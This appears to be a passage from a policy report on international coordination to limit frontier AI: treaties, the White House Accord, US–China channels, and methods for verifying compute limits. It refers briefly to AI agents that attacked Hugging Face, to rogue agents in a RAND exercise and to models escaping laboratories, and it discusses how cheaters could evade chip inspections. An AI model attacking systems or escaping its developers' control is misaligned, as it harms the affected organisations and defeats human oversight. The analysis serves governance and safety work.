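|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US project to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

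These are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, so it is unsurprising that the halt does best. The judgements also assume that states manage to set one up, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. Their view that a halt carries a medium risk of a lasting bad regime is more informative, because it counts against the option they prefer.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis and liberty

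Bostrom makes a more general case for strong world institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a discovery that anyone could set off an atomic explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Nuclear weapons turned out to be much harder to make, but nobody knew that beforehand.

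The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone abhors, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

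He distinguishes technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction from those that give powerful states a reason to cause it. A dangerous open-weight model would be an example of the first, and a reckless race between the United States and China an example of the second. A treaty might end the race, but it would do nothing about individuals unless the states also policed their own people very thoroughly.

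This reasoning leads Bostrom to consider a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI and officials watch for forbidden activity. He doesn't recommend building one now, but thinks some black balls might leave no alternative. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise this reasoning for turning to mass surveillance when societies could choose not to develop the dangerous technologies. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because "at some point" has no deadline. And later inventions, such as vaccines, can make an earlier black ball harmless.

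The most serious worry is that global coordination could itself lead to catastrophe by creating a world government that becomes tyrannical. People could not flee it as they can flee a tyrannical country. If such a government had a 1% chance of turning tyrannical each year (a figure invented for illustration), the chance that it would do so within a century would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

As long as dangerous AI systems require huge data centres, inspectors can enforce limits by watching a few hundred buildings, without watching anyone at home. But as training gets cheaper, they would have to watch universities, then small companies, and eventually anybody with a good computer. Anyone who cares about liberty therefore has a reason to prefer an early agreement, made while there is little to inspect, and to insist that it cannot expand without fresh consent.

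### How global is "global"?

The argument's conclusion applies to actors capable of building a frontier model, and most states are not. A danger and the effects of a rule can both be global even if not every government signs an agreement.

A minimal coalition would need the United States and China, which together have about 82% of AI computing power and nearly all the leading developers. It would also need Taiwan for its processors, South Korea for its memory chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. That is five governments instead of more than 190. Getting all five to sign would still be awkward, because China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state.

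A coalition of democracies would be easier to assemble, but it would leave out China, the main competitor. If its members had a six-month lead and slowed to half speed while China continued at full speed, they would lose the lead in a year and gain six months for safety work. The extra time might be useful, but it would only delay the problem. Toda Peace Institute likewise argues that governance must extend beyond a democratic coalition. It wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards, and a body with wider legitimacy to restrict the most dangerous systems.

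The five governments could probably keep a dangerous capability out of other hands for a few years. Suppose training it takes A chips today, outsiders can quietly assemble B chips, and the computing needed halves every h months. Outsiders could then train it after

t = h × log₂(A / B) months.

If A is 100,000 and B is 1,000, Epoch AI's central estimate of eight months for h gives about 4.4 years, and its plausible range of 5 to 14 months gives 2.8 to 7.8 years. If outsiders could assemble 10,000 chips, the central figure falls to 2.2 years. The coalition might get longer, since much of the progress that makes training cheaper comes from the laboratories it would be restraining. It might also get no time at all if somebody stole the weights and published them.

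Even without cheap training, the coalition would have to widen if developers moved to countries outside it, if a company such as France's Mistral published a model that the members had agreed not to release, or if new chip factories opened elsewhere. The Conficker defenders had to widen their group when the worm's author changed the program and three companies were no longer enough. The AI coalition could at least give countries a reason to join by selling chips only to those that accepted its rules, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

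Members might also cheat, and how much they would gain depends on how strict the agreement is and how quickly the others notice. If everyone has agreed to go at half speed, a member that secretly continues at full speed for six months gains three months on the others. Under a complete halt, it would gain six. Poor inspections therefore do less harm under moderate limits, though such limits also leave less time to make AI safe.

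Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, considers cooperation on this scale "highly unrealistic" today, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. She may well be right about a full slowdown. But the members could begin with a narrow ban that each would want even if the others cheated, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. They could use it to find out whether they can trust one another with a larger agreement.

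## What coordination exists, what has been proposed, and whether it can be verified

People use the word "coordination" for three things. Sharing information means telling others about incidents, test results or dangers. A joint emergency response means several companies or governments act together once something has gone wrong. Limiting what may be built means each party gives up something it could otherwise do, which takes far more trust than the other two. By December 2026 there was a fair amount of information sharing and very little preparation for a joint emergency response. No international agreement limited how capable a model anyone could build.

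### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, in training and in use. An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check that this monitoring works, and both are to report their findings to a committee of independent board members.

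The promise about hacking applies closely to the July attack on Hugging Face. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue, and an internal team whose job was to question such decisions might have overruled them.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

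CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date too. These deadlines make the Accord easier to judge, since outsiders will at least be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has seen anything important.

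The Accord also lacks some important companies. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese developer took part. The document leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a system that is mostly voluntary for now and includes a scheme from June for the government to examine frontier models before release. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

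### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives much the same account from the Chinese side. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

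On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The incident channel would let either government warn the other directly, but a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

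Those details matter because a hotline is useful only if the person answering it can reach the right people at any hour. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sat in a public tip-off inbox for almost 36 hours, and during the Conficker emergency some of ICANN's contact details for national registries were out of date.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations the understanding covers. The agreement is so vague that it would be hard to accuse either side of breaking it.

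None of this limits what either country builds. After the September summit, Trump said the United States would not slow down and that he did not want to open its AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An agreement with real inspections would require him to reverse both positions.

### The United Nations and the national institutes

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence before they act but may be too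 late if they wait until the evidence is clear. The next annual report is due before a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

The panel has no power to regulate, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. It can still support an agreement by giving governments a common account of the danger, since their beliefs about it affect whether they race. Scientists from many countries are more likely to persuade Beijing than Anthropic is.

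Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Writing more rules would not give them that expertise. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the panel's finding that over 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines already exist, and that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

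A few governments do have the expertise. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 to develop tests together. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability within about a week of the model's announcement, and they didn't need the network's other members or a treaty to do so.

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law that covers many states. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It mostly applies to models that developers put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, like the one mainly responsible for the July attack.

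| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they have to do | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Monitor models, hire auditors, report to the board | Bad publicity, and perhaps a law later |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Exchange views and warn of serious incidents | Nothing specified |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Two governments | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Nothing specified |
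| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Assess the evidence | Not applicable, since it binds no government |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Develop and share tests | Nothing specified |
| EU AI Act | Developers that sell in the EU | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

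### Who would respond to an emergency

RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents divides the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. The AI Security Institute did all three within an hour of its alert in July because its own staff could carry out every step. A response involving several organisations can stall whenever one has to pass the problem to another.

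RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise gives some idea of how senior government officials would respond in a crisis. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, four times, and the players struggled most to work out who or what was attacking. If a foreign state was responsible, American officials might threaten it or retaliate. If nobody controlled the agents, the officials would need that same state's help, so a wrong guess could lead them to threaten the country they most needed to work with.

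Four runs with invented events cannot show how often real officials would make that mistake. But Hugging Face's wrong guesses in July suggest that the difficulty also exists outside the game.

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would help only partly. If the United States asked China whether it was behind an attack, a denial would be almost worthless, because a guilty government would deny it too. Technical evidence is much better. Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July attack by comparing their records, and two governments could agree in advance on which records to exchange and how quickly. They would have to reveal some of what their own networks had recorded, which intelligence agencies tend to dislike.

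*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing a model before release, and neglect how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed. It attributes this neglect to free-riding and proposes borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations commit in advance to shared procedures and have permanent forums for coordination.

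That explanation is persuasive, and it implies that voluntary plans will remain thin unless someone else funds or requires them. The cost is not large, though. A useful first exercise would need only a few companies, a hosting service and two or three governments, and could use the July attack as its scenario. It would measure how long Hugging Face took to find someone at OpenAI with the authority to end the agents' runs.

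### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

MIRI has published the most detailed proposal for limiting which AI systems may be built, a full draft agreement titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, which would set up a technical body to monitor compliance and adjust the rules. Members could keep using today's AI.

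The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only after reporting them and accepting monitoring. The cap on further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³, because developers can make a model much more capable after its main training.

These limits are strict. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 66 times as much computing as the ceiling allows, and even Kimi K2.5 nearly six times as much. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run at the ceiling would cost only about $1.7 million. The draft would therefore stop many ordinary companies and the leading laboratories from training new models of the kind they train now.

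The rules on chips are meant to make those limits enforceable. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that the technical body monitors. The body would also monitor chip factories, so that it could register new chips as soon as they were made, and would check what the chips were doing.

The number 16 follows fairly well from the training limits. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small experiments but would need years to break the main ban.

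Better algorithms would undermine this. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, then after five years those 16 chips could do in one year what would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations today, roughly half the computing used to train GPT-5. The draft would therefore also have members ban research that makes AI training more efficient or violations harder to detect, and it would let the technical body lower the training limits if methods improved anyway.

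The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to accept. It would restrict what scientists may think about and publish, while a ban on large training runs affects a few companies with huge data centers. Much of the forbidden work would also look like ordinary mathematics or computer science, and some of it might help with safety. Scher and colleagues reply that without the research ban, the limits on chips would gradually stop working. They seem to be right, so the choice is between restricting research and accepting that the agreement will gain only a few years.

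Members could investigate suspected violations through short-notice inspections, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. If a state broke the rules, the others could begin with measures such as trade sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or destroy its AI hardware, and they could do the same to a country that had never joined. This last resort resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that the member states would have agreed beforehand on the limits and how to check for violations.

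Enforcement against a small country might be credible, but it is much harder to believe that the coalition would bomb data centres in the United States or China, the two countries whose cheating would matter most. Between them, the agreement would depend on each fearing that the other would resume the race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

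### Non-proliferation instead of a halt

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a less demanding plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Besides threats of sabotage, it includes measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. Developers would protect their models' weights against theft, build safeguards into the models, and check the identity of customers who wanted help with dangerous subjects.

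Both proposals need governments to know where the chips are. But under the draft agreement, the United States and China would have to stop frontier training themselves, while under non-proliferation they would only have to stop others from catching up. That makes non-proliferation far easier to negotiate. The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, even while they were building thousands of their own.

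Non-proliferation would also solve only part of the problem. Chip tracking and customer checks would make it harder for a criminal group to use a frontier model, but would do nothing about one that escaped from a leading laboratory. All the agents in the 2026 incidents came from companies and institutes that would pass any such check. If a company published the weights of a comparable model, it would spread without being stolen. Non-proliferation therefore needs a rule on open-weight releases, on which France, China and the United States have different interests.

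### How inspectors would check

Verification starts with an inventory of chips. Because so few companies make advanced processors and memory, inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory, track it to its owner, and check periodically whether it was still there.

The weak point is the chips already in circulation, including the several hundred thousand that smugglers may have brought into China. Even if an inventory covered 99.9% of the world's roughly 16 million H100 equivalents, the missing 16,000 could complete a run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in under two days and match GPT-5's training compute in about four months.

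Large numbers of those chips are still hard to hide once they are running. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them use around 140 megawatts. Satellites can detect the building, its power lines and its heat. But 1,000 chips use only 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out at an ordinary factory, and a cheater could divide the chips between several sites. Inspectors would then depend on tips, purchase records and intelligence.

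Finding a data centre does not show what happens inside it. An operator might claim that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a new model. Training and answering questions look increasingly alike, because in much of today's training a model attempts problems and learns from the results.

Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would hand over an account of its training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether they got the same results. They would also examine a random sample of chips for records that did not fit the account. If a forbidden run uses n of the world's C chips and inspectors examine s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

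1 − (1 − n/C)^s.

For a 95% chance, s has to be about 3C/n. The table is calculated for 16 million chips, assuming that a forbidden run takes 100,000 of them today and that the computing needed halves every eight months.

| Years from now | Chips needed for the forbidden run | Chips to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 480 |
| 2.2 | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| 4.4 | 1,000 | 48,000 |

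Examining 480 chips is easy, and examining 48,000 would be a large but possible job. A fall in compute needs therefore does not quickly make this method impractical, if the forbidden run uses chips from the inventory. It hampers the search for hidden sites much more, because 1,000 chips fit in a small building and inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

Features built into the chips could help with verification. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. Chips could also sign a record of how much computing they have done, or stop working without a licence.

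A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing. Someone with physical access to the chip may be able to tamper with the more elaborate features, which older chips lack entirely. China would also suspect that an American chip with a reporting function was spying, and the United States would suspect the same of Chinese chips. Both might trust a simple device that engineers from the two countries had built together, but it would take time to design and test.

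Companies also worry about their secrets, because inspectors who can confirm that a training run was legal may learn how to copy it. Repeating the calculations on a sealed machine that outputs only "match" or "no match" would reduce that risk. But it would also limit what inspectors could notice by accident, which has often been useful.

Hardware checks would not detect a researcher who had a better idea and kept it secret. To verify the research ban, inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and tracking where the leading scientists worked. They might notice if 50 of the best-known AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town, but probably not if five unknown researchers did.

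### Missiles and biological weapons

Two Cold War treaties show how much verification depends on what inspectors have to look for. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991. Each side counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and stationed inspectors outside a factory in the other's country. The inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019.

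The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that they would expose its companies' secrets.

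Inspectors would probably do fairly well at enforcing a limit on huge training runs, but badly at enforcing a ban on ideas. Large data centres are closer to missiles, which are large, have one purpose and come from known factories. AI research is closer to growing dangerous bacteria, because a laboratory that does this may look just like one that makes vaccines.

Even the limit on training would be harder to verify than the INF Treaty. Once the banned missiles had been destroyed, finding one proved a violation. Under an AI agreement, most chips would remain in legal use, so inspectors would have to show that an owner had used permitted chips for a forbidden purpose. A complete ban on advanced chips would be easier to verify, but it would end most of AI's benefits, and few governments would consider it.

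### What a few states could start without the rest

The United States and China could make their incident channel work without other countries. They would need to name the officials who answer it, specify which kinds of incident require a warning, and practise using it. Neither would have to give up an advantage or allow inspections. Australia and other likely victims would want a similar arrangement with Washington, since most of the companies whose agents might attack them are American.

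An inventory of new chips needs cooperation from slightly more countries, but not from China. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could register nearly all advanced AI chips at the factory, and American designers could add location checks to them. China might see this as another export control, but it would have more reason to accept the registry if it also covered American data centres and Chinese officials could see the totals.

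Friendly governments could also test inspections on each other. Britain and the United States might let a joint team check a training run at one willing company and record how often the team missed a deliberate violation. The Accord's auditors could take part, since they will need access to the same systems. A failed trial would do little harm, and the methods would be ready if relations with China improved. However, trials take time, and inspectors have to find smaller numbers of chips as time passes.

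Limits on frontier training, by contrast, would require the United States and China to begin together. If the United States and its allies adopted MIRI's ceiling alone, Chinese developers could overtake them within months. The two countries might start with a ceiling somewhat above their largest current training runs, which would restrict them little at first and which inspectors could check at a few dozen sites. They could tighten it later if the inspections worked. A ban on research should come last, if at all, because it is the most intrusive measure and the one where cheating would be easiest to hide.
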